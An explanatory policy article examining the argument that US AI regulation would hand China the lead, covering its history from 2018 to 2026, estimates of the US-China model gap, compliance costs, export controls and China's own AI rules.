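# The "if we regulate, China wins" argument against unilateral AI restraint

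## What the argument claims and who makes it

The race objection is the claim that a country should not restrain its own AI companies, because a rival would then overtake it. In the United States the rival is nearly always China, and the argument is usually shortened to "if we regulate, China wins". Technology executives, venture capitalists and, since 2025, the White House have used it against privacy law, antitrust bills, state safety laws, a proposed pause in AI development and even a voluntary testing programme. The objection is to unilateral restraint, meaning rules or a slowdown that one country or company adopts without a matching commitment from its rivals. It mostly does not apply to an agreement that binds both countries.

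Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who thinks the argument is nonsense, put it about as plainly as any supporter has. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he gave the common view as "if we slow down, China won't, and they're going to win the race". That runs several claims together, and a person can accept one of them and reject the next. Written out, there are four:

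1. Rules would slow American AI enough to matter.
2. China does not bind its own companies comparably.
3. China would not follow if the United States held back.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.

The lead here is how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The objection needs all four premises. If a rule barely burdens American companies, it hardly matters what China does. China's current rules are also separate from its response to American restraint. Beijing might regulate heavily for its own reasons and still refuse to match an American pause, or regulate little today and agree to more as part of a deal. Premise 4 is a comparison, so someone who thinks losing the lead would be a disaster still has to estimate the harms that go unprevented.

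### How much restraint

The argument's strength depends a lot on what it opposes. Light rules require companies to disclose, test, report or submit to audits, but leave them free to build and release products. Heavy rules, such as licences, approval before release or broad liability, can stop a product or delay it for a long time. A slowdown deliberately reduces how fast AI capabilities improve, and a pause stops improvement entirely.

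When the argument is used against a slowdown, premise 1 is true almost by definition. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would shrink by six months, and it would keep shrinking for as long as the policy lasted. The dispute is then over how China would respond and what the lead is worth. By contrast, an approval step that holds each release for three months sets the public frontier back by three months once, and the company can train its next model while it waits. A duty to publish a safety plan mostly takes up staff time, and anyone who says it would shorten the lead by months needs to explain how.

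People have mostly used the same words to object to pauses and to disclosure, although one would expect them to press the objection much harder against pauses.

### From Facebook to SB 1047

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used an early version of the argument before the Senate in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer also captured his notes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes his prepared line on breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

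For some years, the argument mainly targeted privacy and antitrust rules. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills in the House. Former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce then made the same point about a federal privacy bill, citing a "global race with China to lead the world in AI".

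Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote in 2021. According to Transformer, they wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. None of this is an argument against regulation, and export controls, which limit American sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, are themselves rules that cost American sellers money. The commission's contribution was closer to premise 4. It gave respectable, bipartisan support to the claim that the lead matters a great deal, which other people could then use to argue against whatever they opposed.

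Schmidt himself used it against restraint two years later. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and others signed a letter asking companies to stop developing the most advanced systems for six months. Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed this "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). But in the same interview he said that the concerns "could be understated", and he worried that companies would "rush to release without knowing what we're doing".

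Schmidt's argument against government rules was unrelated to China. He thought officials would be "clumsy" because so few of them understood the technology, and that the industry should first try to write its own guardrails. He repeated this in May 2023 on NBC's *Meet the Press* (covered in Fortune, 2023). He used China only to argue against the pause, where the objection is strongest, so people who cite him against disclosure laws are applying that argument to a policy he didn't use it against.

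His view of the race has since shifted. At a Washington conference in May 2026 he said that he had put the gap at one to two years a year earlier, but that the latest analysis made it less than six months. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports him saying that the chip controls he had worked for were starting to fail. He disliked China's push for open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they are largely outside American control, or anybody's. In October he told a San Francisco audience that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with good reason to favor that message. He does not withdraw his objection to a pause in either account. It is also not clear whether a shorter lead should strengthen or weaken that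 objection, since the United States would have less to lose by pausing but also less to spare.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests heavily in AI, went much further in "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. As Transformer quotes him, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China, and not the West, might win global dominance. Even if he is right, that would not quite settle premise 4 for every rule, light or heavy, because a rule that slightly raises the chance of the greatest risk may still be worth having if it halves the chance of a smaller one. His ranking of the risks also doesn't show how much any given rule would change them, which is the question in premise 1.

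In 2024 opponents used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill with a real chance of becoming law. It would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release and let the state's attorney general sue them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their assembly members. The warning did not distinguish between the duty to test, which is a light rule, and the power to sue, which made the bill somewhat heavier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

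### In the White House

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed American investors and officials. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, linked the two events in a remark, quoted by Transformer, that is a short and fairly complete statement of the argument. He said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

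Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025 is a weaker example of the argument than its reputation suggests. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, never names China. He speaks of "hostile foreign adversaries" who use AI to censor and surveil, and of "authoritarian regimes" that have stolen it for military ends. He also mentions cheap, subsidised exports, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", a clear reference to China. He warns that dealing with such regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". But the policies he proposes in response are security measures to protect American chips and models from theft and close the routes by which adversaries get them. He does not say that regulating American companies would give those regimes the lead.

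He does name Europe, complaining of the "massive regulations" under the EU's Digital Services Act and the "endless legal compliance costs" that its privacy law, the GDPR, imposes on small firms. He also objects to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Excessive regulation, he says, could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and the future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he adds that this doesn't mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". These remarks assert premise 1, backed by a warning about national decline. He doesn't discuss China's own rules or its likely response.

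*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary from the free-market think tank R Street, argued that if regulation hobbled American companies, "autocratic governments" would fill the void, and it named China as the state that stood to gain. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported that China signed the summit's closing declaration on safe and inclusive AI along with more than sixty other countries, while the United States and Britain declined. A general pledge demands little of its signatories, so China's signature is weak evidence of what it would accept in a more demanding agreement.

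Vance came closer to the full objection in May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because if the United States paused, China might not. This is premise 3, but he put it as an open question, and he was discussing a pause, the case where that question is strongest.

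The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the claim that the country is racing for "global dominance" in AI. It says the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to stay ahead, and it tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. The plan is more careful about the states. It says federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", and agencies should consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding that money. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work. But it says the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws" that are not "unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan doesn't specify who decides which laws are prudent.

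The rest of the plan, which the policy database behind AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, contains a good deal of regulation. Several of the measures bear directly on safety or on China:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, is to evaluate frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would do this in partnership with the developers.
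- The Commerce Department is to write new export controls on components of chipmaking equipment, and to explore ways of verifying where advanced chips physically are.
- Research institutions that take federal money must order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. The authors want enforcement here "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

The compulsory measures fall on chip and equipment makers and on biology labs, while AI developers are only invited to cooperate. Still, the White House included testing in a plan about winning a race. It reasons that because American models are ahead, their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. On that view, a leading country has more reason to test its models.

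The plan used funding to discourage state laws. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, goes further. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future. It raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and, according to Transformer, to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

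In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more modest draft bill that would, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models but not state laws on their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would instead require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than fifty deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Breaches could cost up to $1 million a day. Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI". Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the present floor on state AI laws into "a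 federal ceiling".

Obernolte and Carson disagree about who writes the rules and whether states may add to them. The useful part of the race objection here is the claim that fifty sets of rules cost more to comply with than one. That claim is easier to believe than premise 1 in general, but it is not an argument against a single strict national standard.

In May 2026, Trump used the objection to explain why he had cancelled the signing of an order hours before the ceremony. The order would have created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models ninety days before their public release. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a version that cut the ninety days to thirty. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recounts this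 in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). He replies that China has regulated AI far more heavily than either version would have and has largely caught up anyway.

A test that a company may refuse is perhaps the lightest form of restraint. One could reasonably argue that voluntary testing tends to become expected, and that ninety days is a long time when the lead is about six months, but Trump didn't make that argument in his remark. In three years, people had gone from using the objection against a six-month halt to using it against an optional test, with hardly a change in wording.

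By September 2026 the argument was again being used against a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called on AI companies to slow the rate of advance, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had echoed him. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump had said much the same two days earlier. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Johnson's reply from a Reuters report. Only the first half of that reply is the race objection, since China's progress has no bearing on whether American companies can regulate themselves.

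### The charge of self-interest

Many critics attack the people who make the argument rather than its premises. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called the idea that regulation would lose the race a "fraud" by companies that want to make money. In an op-ed summarised by Axios, he wrote that the only value guiding the AI industry "is the pursuit of profit". Murphy accepts that there is a race and wants American standards to prevail over Chinese ones, but he disputes premise 1 because he thinks this requires regulation.

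The AI Now Institute objects that, over several years, rivalry with China has been used to argue against antitrust and privacy law and for public funding of AI, and that large technology companies stood to gain each time. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which both warned officials about China, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times and tied every request to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. Altman had told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

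AI companies disagree about which policies the race with China requires. Anthropic has invoked China to argue for tighter chip export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company favors the policy that suits its business, so concern about China is probably not what persuades people inside those companies.

A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and Transformer grants that some of the people who tell the race story believe it for good reasons. Supporters of regulation can also be accused of self-interest. In Paris, Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation is for. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic. And in September 2026, company heads asked for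 a slower pace and politicians responded by citing China, which the profit motive does not easily explain.

Motive should count when deciding how far to trust a claim that outsiders cannot check. Much of the evidence on premise 1 is of that kind, because the companies know what compliance costs them and have a reason to exaggerate it. Nobody needs to rely on the companies for premise 2, because China publishes its regulations.

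## The premise that rules would cost the United States its lead

Whether a rule would make the United States lose its lead depends on how long the lead is and how much of it the rule would use up. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months, partly because people are measuring different things.

### How long the lead is

In the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on an index of AI benchmarks and found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored as high 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until the next release, so a single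 reading partly reflects where the companies are in their release cycles.

The gap between open-weight and closed models differs from the gap between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so the United States trails China by about three months in open models while leading overall. But Raschka's figure does limit how large the national gap can be. Because Kimi is Chinese, China can be at most 93 days behind on this index, and it could be closer if a Chinese company sells a better closed model. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), thought in July that the earlier Kimi K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. If so, the two gaps were the same at that time. These comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka points out that companies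 may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

In the spring, the US government's testing office estimated a much longer lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American ones that were only two months old. CAISI combined nine benchmarks across five fields using a method from exam marking, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, with even odds when the two are equal. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which on CAISI's scale means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as good.

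Most of that difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 nearly tied on mathematics contests, but on an unpublished programming benchmark DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A company can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. The model's lag is therefore probably closer to eight months than two.

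Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. It beat the leading American models in a test of coding front ends, the parts of programs that users see, and Axios titled its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts said the gap could narrow to "weeks". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more cautious. He thought the gap, which people had put at six to nine months, had fallen to perhaps three to five.

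Kimi K3 did less well on cybersecurity tests. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had models attack a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. In October Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the gap in cyber capability between open-weight and closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* named GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. Some of that gap may be deliberate, since Moonshot limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

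Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. But that lead is in test scores, and a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain.

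In late 2026, the United States appears to have a public lead of about three months in general ability, perhaps longer on tests that companies cannot prepare for, and six or seven months in cybersecurity. The lead also appears to be shrinking on several of these measurements. Supporters of the race objection are right that the United States has little lead to give up.

### What light rules cost

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are the main American examples of light rules for frontier models. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026),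 fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The main duties don't apply to a ten-person startup, so the complaint that safety rules crush small firms doesn't fit either law well.

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He put the cost of training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, at $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would then add at most 0.1%. His estimate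 of training costs may be too high, but if the true cost were a tenth of his lower figure, testing would still add only 1%.

Alexander's 0.1% figure covered only the testing budget. Some people who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and they suggested a total ten times higher, about 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for what he expected safety advocates to ask for next, which was outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. His final estimate was therefore 1–2%, and critics who attack only the 0.1% are attacking a number he had already raised. The higher estimate is less certain, though, because it rests on the impressions of a few unnamed employees.

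Alexander also estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute and that a tenfold advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years. If the same proportional change in compute always changes the lead by the same amount of time, a 2% loss of compute would shorten the lead by roughly three to six days, and a 10% loss would shorten it by two to four weeks. The measured lead is much shorter than one to two years, so either compute adds less time than he thought or Chinese companies make up the difference in other ways, such as distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). If a tenfold advantage adds only six months, a 2% loss would shorten the lead by less than two days.

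The financial cost of regulation is easier to estimate than its other effects. A release that has to wait for approval loses time, which a percentage of a training budget doesn't measure. Alexander doesn't estimate legal risk separately either. A company can plan for a small fixed fine, but it might hold back a product if it faces broad liability and can't predict what a court would decide.

The work of complying with differing state laws could also add up. Illinois has passed a third law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. With three similar laws, a company can mostly write one plan and meet the shortest deadline. Fifty conflicting laws would be a real burden, although nobody seems to have a good estimate of its size.

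Light rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Alexander argues that better security against an escaping AI also helps keep out Chinese spies. Chip tracking would make smuggling harder. He also thinks modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. The security argument seems the strongest, because the United States would lose its lead at once if a model were stolen, but requiring companies to describe their security is a fairly weak way to improve it.

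### A delay and a slower pace

Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is six months and every new American model has to wait 30 days for testing before its release. The lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because the delay doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. The lead would shrink by at most a month, and possibly less, because companies already test their models before release and could do some of that work during the 30 days.

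Suppose instead that a rule cuts the pace of American progress by 20% while China's stays the same. Each month, the United States makes as much progress as it used to make in 0.8 months, so its lead shrinks by 0.2 months. A six-month lead would last 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months, and a three-month lead would last 15.

| Illustrative rule | Six-month lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day test before each release | Falls to 5 months, then holds | Falls to 2 months, then holds |
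| Pace cut by 1% | Gone in 50 years | Gone in 25 years |
| Pace cut by 20% | Gone in 30 months | Gone in 15 months |

The 1% row roughly corresponds to Alexander's estimate, assuming that a 1% higher cost makes progress 1% slower. At that rate, the rule hardly matters to the race. A 20% slowdown would matter a great deal, unless China slows down too. The 30-day test is more debatable than critics of the race objection tend to admit. A month is a third of a three-month lead, and losing a month of sales may matter to a company. But the company can still use the model internally while it waits.

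### The evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that rules can hurt technology companies comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies worldwide by how exposed they were to the law through sales to Europe. Profits at exposed companies fell by 8% and sales by 2%. Profits at small technology companies fell by nearly twice the average percentage, while the law barely affected large ones.

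Other researchers found damage to new products. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied apps in Google's Play store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them. The number of new apps fell by half. This is a large effect, and a survey of compliance budgets would miss the apps that were never released. It counts against the view that the costs of regulation are always small or exaggerated.

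It is unclear how far this carries over to frontier AI. The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, and it restricts the use of personal data, which many of those apps depended on. SB 53 and RAISE put their main duties on very large companies and do not restrict what they train on. The GDPR also hardly hurt the large technology firms, which are the companies most like frontier developers. Lower profits need not mean slower research, especially in an industry that has been willing to spend far beyond its profits.

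The European evidence fits rules on the use of AI much better. Alexander's example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which as passed required yearly impact assessments from institutions such as schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make important decisions. They also had to notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks that requirements like these could discourage small organisations from using AI, and that China's best chance of winning is to use AI in factories, drones and public services. So he accepts something close to premise 1 for this kind of rule, even though each duty sounds mild. That seems right, so the effect of a rule depends on how many organisations it covers as well as on how light it is.

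### Chips and export controls

Many people who worry about the race think compute, capital and talent matter far more than domestic safety rules. Alexander points out that American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, with no Chinese equivalent, and that Mark Zuckerberg had offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion. The federal bureau that polices chip smuggling had a budget of about $50 million a year.

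The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose projections for 2026 he uses, expected the United States to add 31 times as much compute as China that year if no chips were smuggled, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued as before. Large legal sales of advanced chips would cut the ratio to about two. On the same rough conversion as before, a drop from ten to two equals eight to seventeen months of lead, about eighty times the effect of a 2% rise in training costs. This overstates the immediate effect, because the ratios compare compute added in one year rather than total stock, but the effect would still be much larger than that of the cost increase after a large correction.

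Anthropic argues for combining domestic rules with strict export controls. It endorsed SB 53 and has called for tighter controls on chips, because it thinks the United States can be somewhat cautious at home without losing its lead if it denies China the means to catch up. This position suits Anthropic's business, but it is consistent. It is harder to reconcile opposing a reporting duty because of China with supporting chip sales to China.

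Nvidia and David Sacks argue that controls push China to build its own chips. If Chinese AI companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Chinese suppliers, who then have the customers and money to improve. The United States would lose sales first and its technical advantage later. Schmidt's remark in May 2026 that the controls were starting to fail gives this argument some support, although smuggling could also explain such a failure.

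Alexander replies that China wants to make its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. If it could buy them, it would do so while building its own industry, as it has in other fields. He adds that every chip sold to China is one that an American company cannot use. He also mocks the claim that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, since by that logic strict safety rules would help American engineers. This is a fair answer to the point about efficiency, but it doesn't address the argument about captive customers.

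Much of the dispute is over timing. Alexander writes that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Export controls can be worth having if the next few years of AI development matter most, even if they speed up Chinese chipmaking in the 2030s, but Nvidia's argument looks better if the contest will last for decades. Trump moved partway towards Nvidia's position in December 2025, when he said he would let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

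## The premise that China does not bind its own companies

Premise 2 is false as a statement about Chinese law. By January 2025, when David Sacks complained that nobody had asked whether China would match Biden's AI order, Chinese companies had for seventeen months needed government approval to release a chatbot to the public. Biden's order had mostly required developers of the largest models to report their test results. People who make the race objection can still reply that China's rules restrain the wrong things, or that officials relax them whenever growth is at stake. Both replies have some merit, but how much depends on what the rules require.

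### The rules in order

The first binding rule took effect in March 2022 and covers companies that use algorithms to choose what people in China see in news feeds, short-video apps, search rankings and online shops. These companies may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonable prices, and they must let users switch off personalisation, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of the rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the rule to a 2017 Communist Party backlash against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms decide what news people read. Platforms must therefore also adjust their hot-topic lists by hand to fit government priorities. Officials later added protections for delivery workers scheduled by algorithms.

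The same rule created a registry that regulators reused in their rules on deepfakes and generative AI. A company whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people must file its own security assessment, along with details of how it trained the algorithm and on which data. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

A rule on deepfakes followed in January 2023. It binds companies that offer tools for generating or altering text, voices, images or video, and companies that supply the underlying technology. They must label content that might mislead people, check users' real names and file with the registry. Regulators finished writing the rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months they decided it was inadequate. They kept it in force and added the generative AI measures of August 2023, which cover almost the same applications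 but focus more on text and training data. Sheehan considers these measures by far the most consequential of the Chinese rules.

Since September 2025, China has required companies that generate content with AI to attach both a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and has required platforms to check for them. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. The new article on AI mostly commits the state to support research and monitor risks, and adds few direct duties for companies, although *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, described the amendments as a foundation for governing AI.

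Several narrower rules came later in 2026:

- In March, regulators issued measures on ethics review. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and that some work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs review by outside experts.
- In April, five departments issued rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. They bind public services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, as Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported. Such services may not produce content that encourages minors to do unsafe things or provokes extreme emotional reactions in them, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).
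- In October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

Chinese courts have also set limits on companies. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a case in Hangzhou in which a company said AI could do much of an employee's job, offered him a lower-paid one and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to compensate him.

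China still has no general AI law. In November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on one (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

### What a company must do before release

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface. They require lawful training data, ban content that incites subversion or separatism, and oblige services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. They contain no pass marks. Those come from a national standard that supports the filing process, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology*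 (2025), in force since November 2025. Together they amount to roughly the following procedure:

1. The company samples each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting anything from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use that source. It samples again after collecting and filters whatever it keeps.
2. During training, it treats the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. It also has to check the model regularly for backdoors.
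3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and updates them every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass simply by having its model refuse everything sensitive.
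5. It files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits. After release it must stop any illegal output it finds, retrain the model and report the matter.

Sheehan reports that companies wait for regulators to give them "the green light", so the last step before release, which the measures call a filing, is in practice a heavy requirement to get approval. The 90% figure can mislead, because what counts as "correct" is often a political matter. Eight of the 31 risks concern content that the state prohibits, from subversion to pornography and false information. Nine more concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

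Companies had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already on file, which is a simpler process. The total at the end of 2025 was 748 services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, against 446 in all of 2025. The system does not stop companies from releasing products in large numbers. But the announcement counts only completed filings, so it does not help estimate how many companies failed or gave up.

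### Sheehan's argument

In June 2026, after Trump had cited China to explain why he cancelled the first version of his testing order, Sheehan argued in response that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world.

Sheehan acknowledges that the rules slowed the release of Chinese models at first, and that some companies waited several months for a decision. He also says the requirements led others to leave generative AI for industrial applications. When the measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were already far behind American ones and the gap seemed likely to widen, but Chinese companies began to produce models that competed with American ones on ability and beat them on efficiency. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American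 technology stocks.

His main explanation is that regulation matters less than people in politics assume. Capital, talent and computing power matter much more, and governments talk about regulation because it is the part they control. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba can build at scale. He applies the same reasoning to the United States, which he thinks had regained some of its advantage during the previous year because its companies have more money and computing power.

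He also credits the way China regulates, which officials sum up in the slogan *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly, reuse tools such as the registry, and leave many details to technical standards that companies help write. For example, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud all helped draft the 2025 standard.

Regulators also became quicker and more reasonable through several years of designing tests and reviewing results. When they first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude grasp of the technology, and company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain it. Filing times in Beijing offer some support for this improvement. The city government had cut the average to two months by February 2026, partly through one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to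 2 months* (2026). That is still twice the thirty days in the order Trump signed.

Sheehan says that regulation did not cause China to catch up and that Washington should not simply copy Beijing, two caveats that people who repeat his argument tend to drop. He also thinks many proposals would create paperwork for companies without reducing any risk. He argues that a country can regulate AI while competing in it, which is a much weaker claim than saying that regulation helps.

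### From the 2023 paper to the 2026 argument

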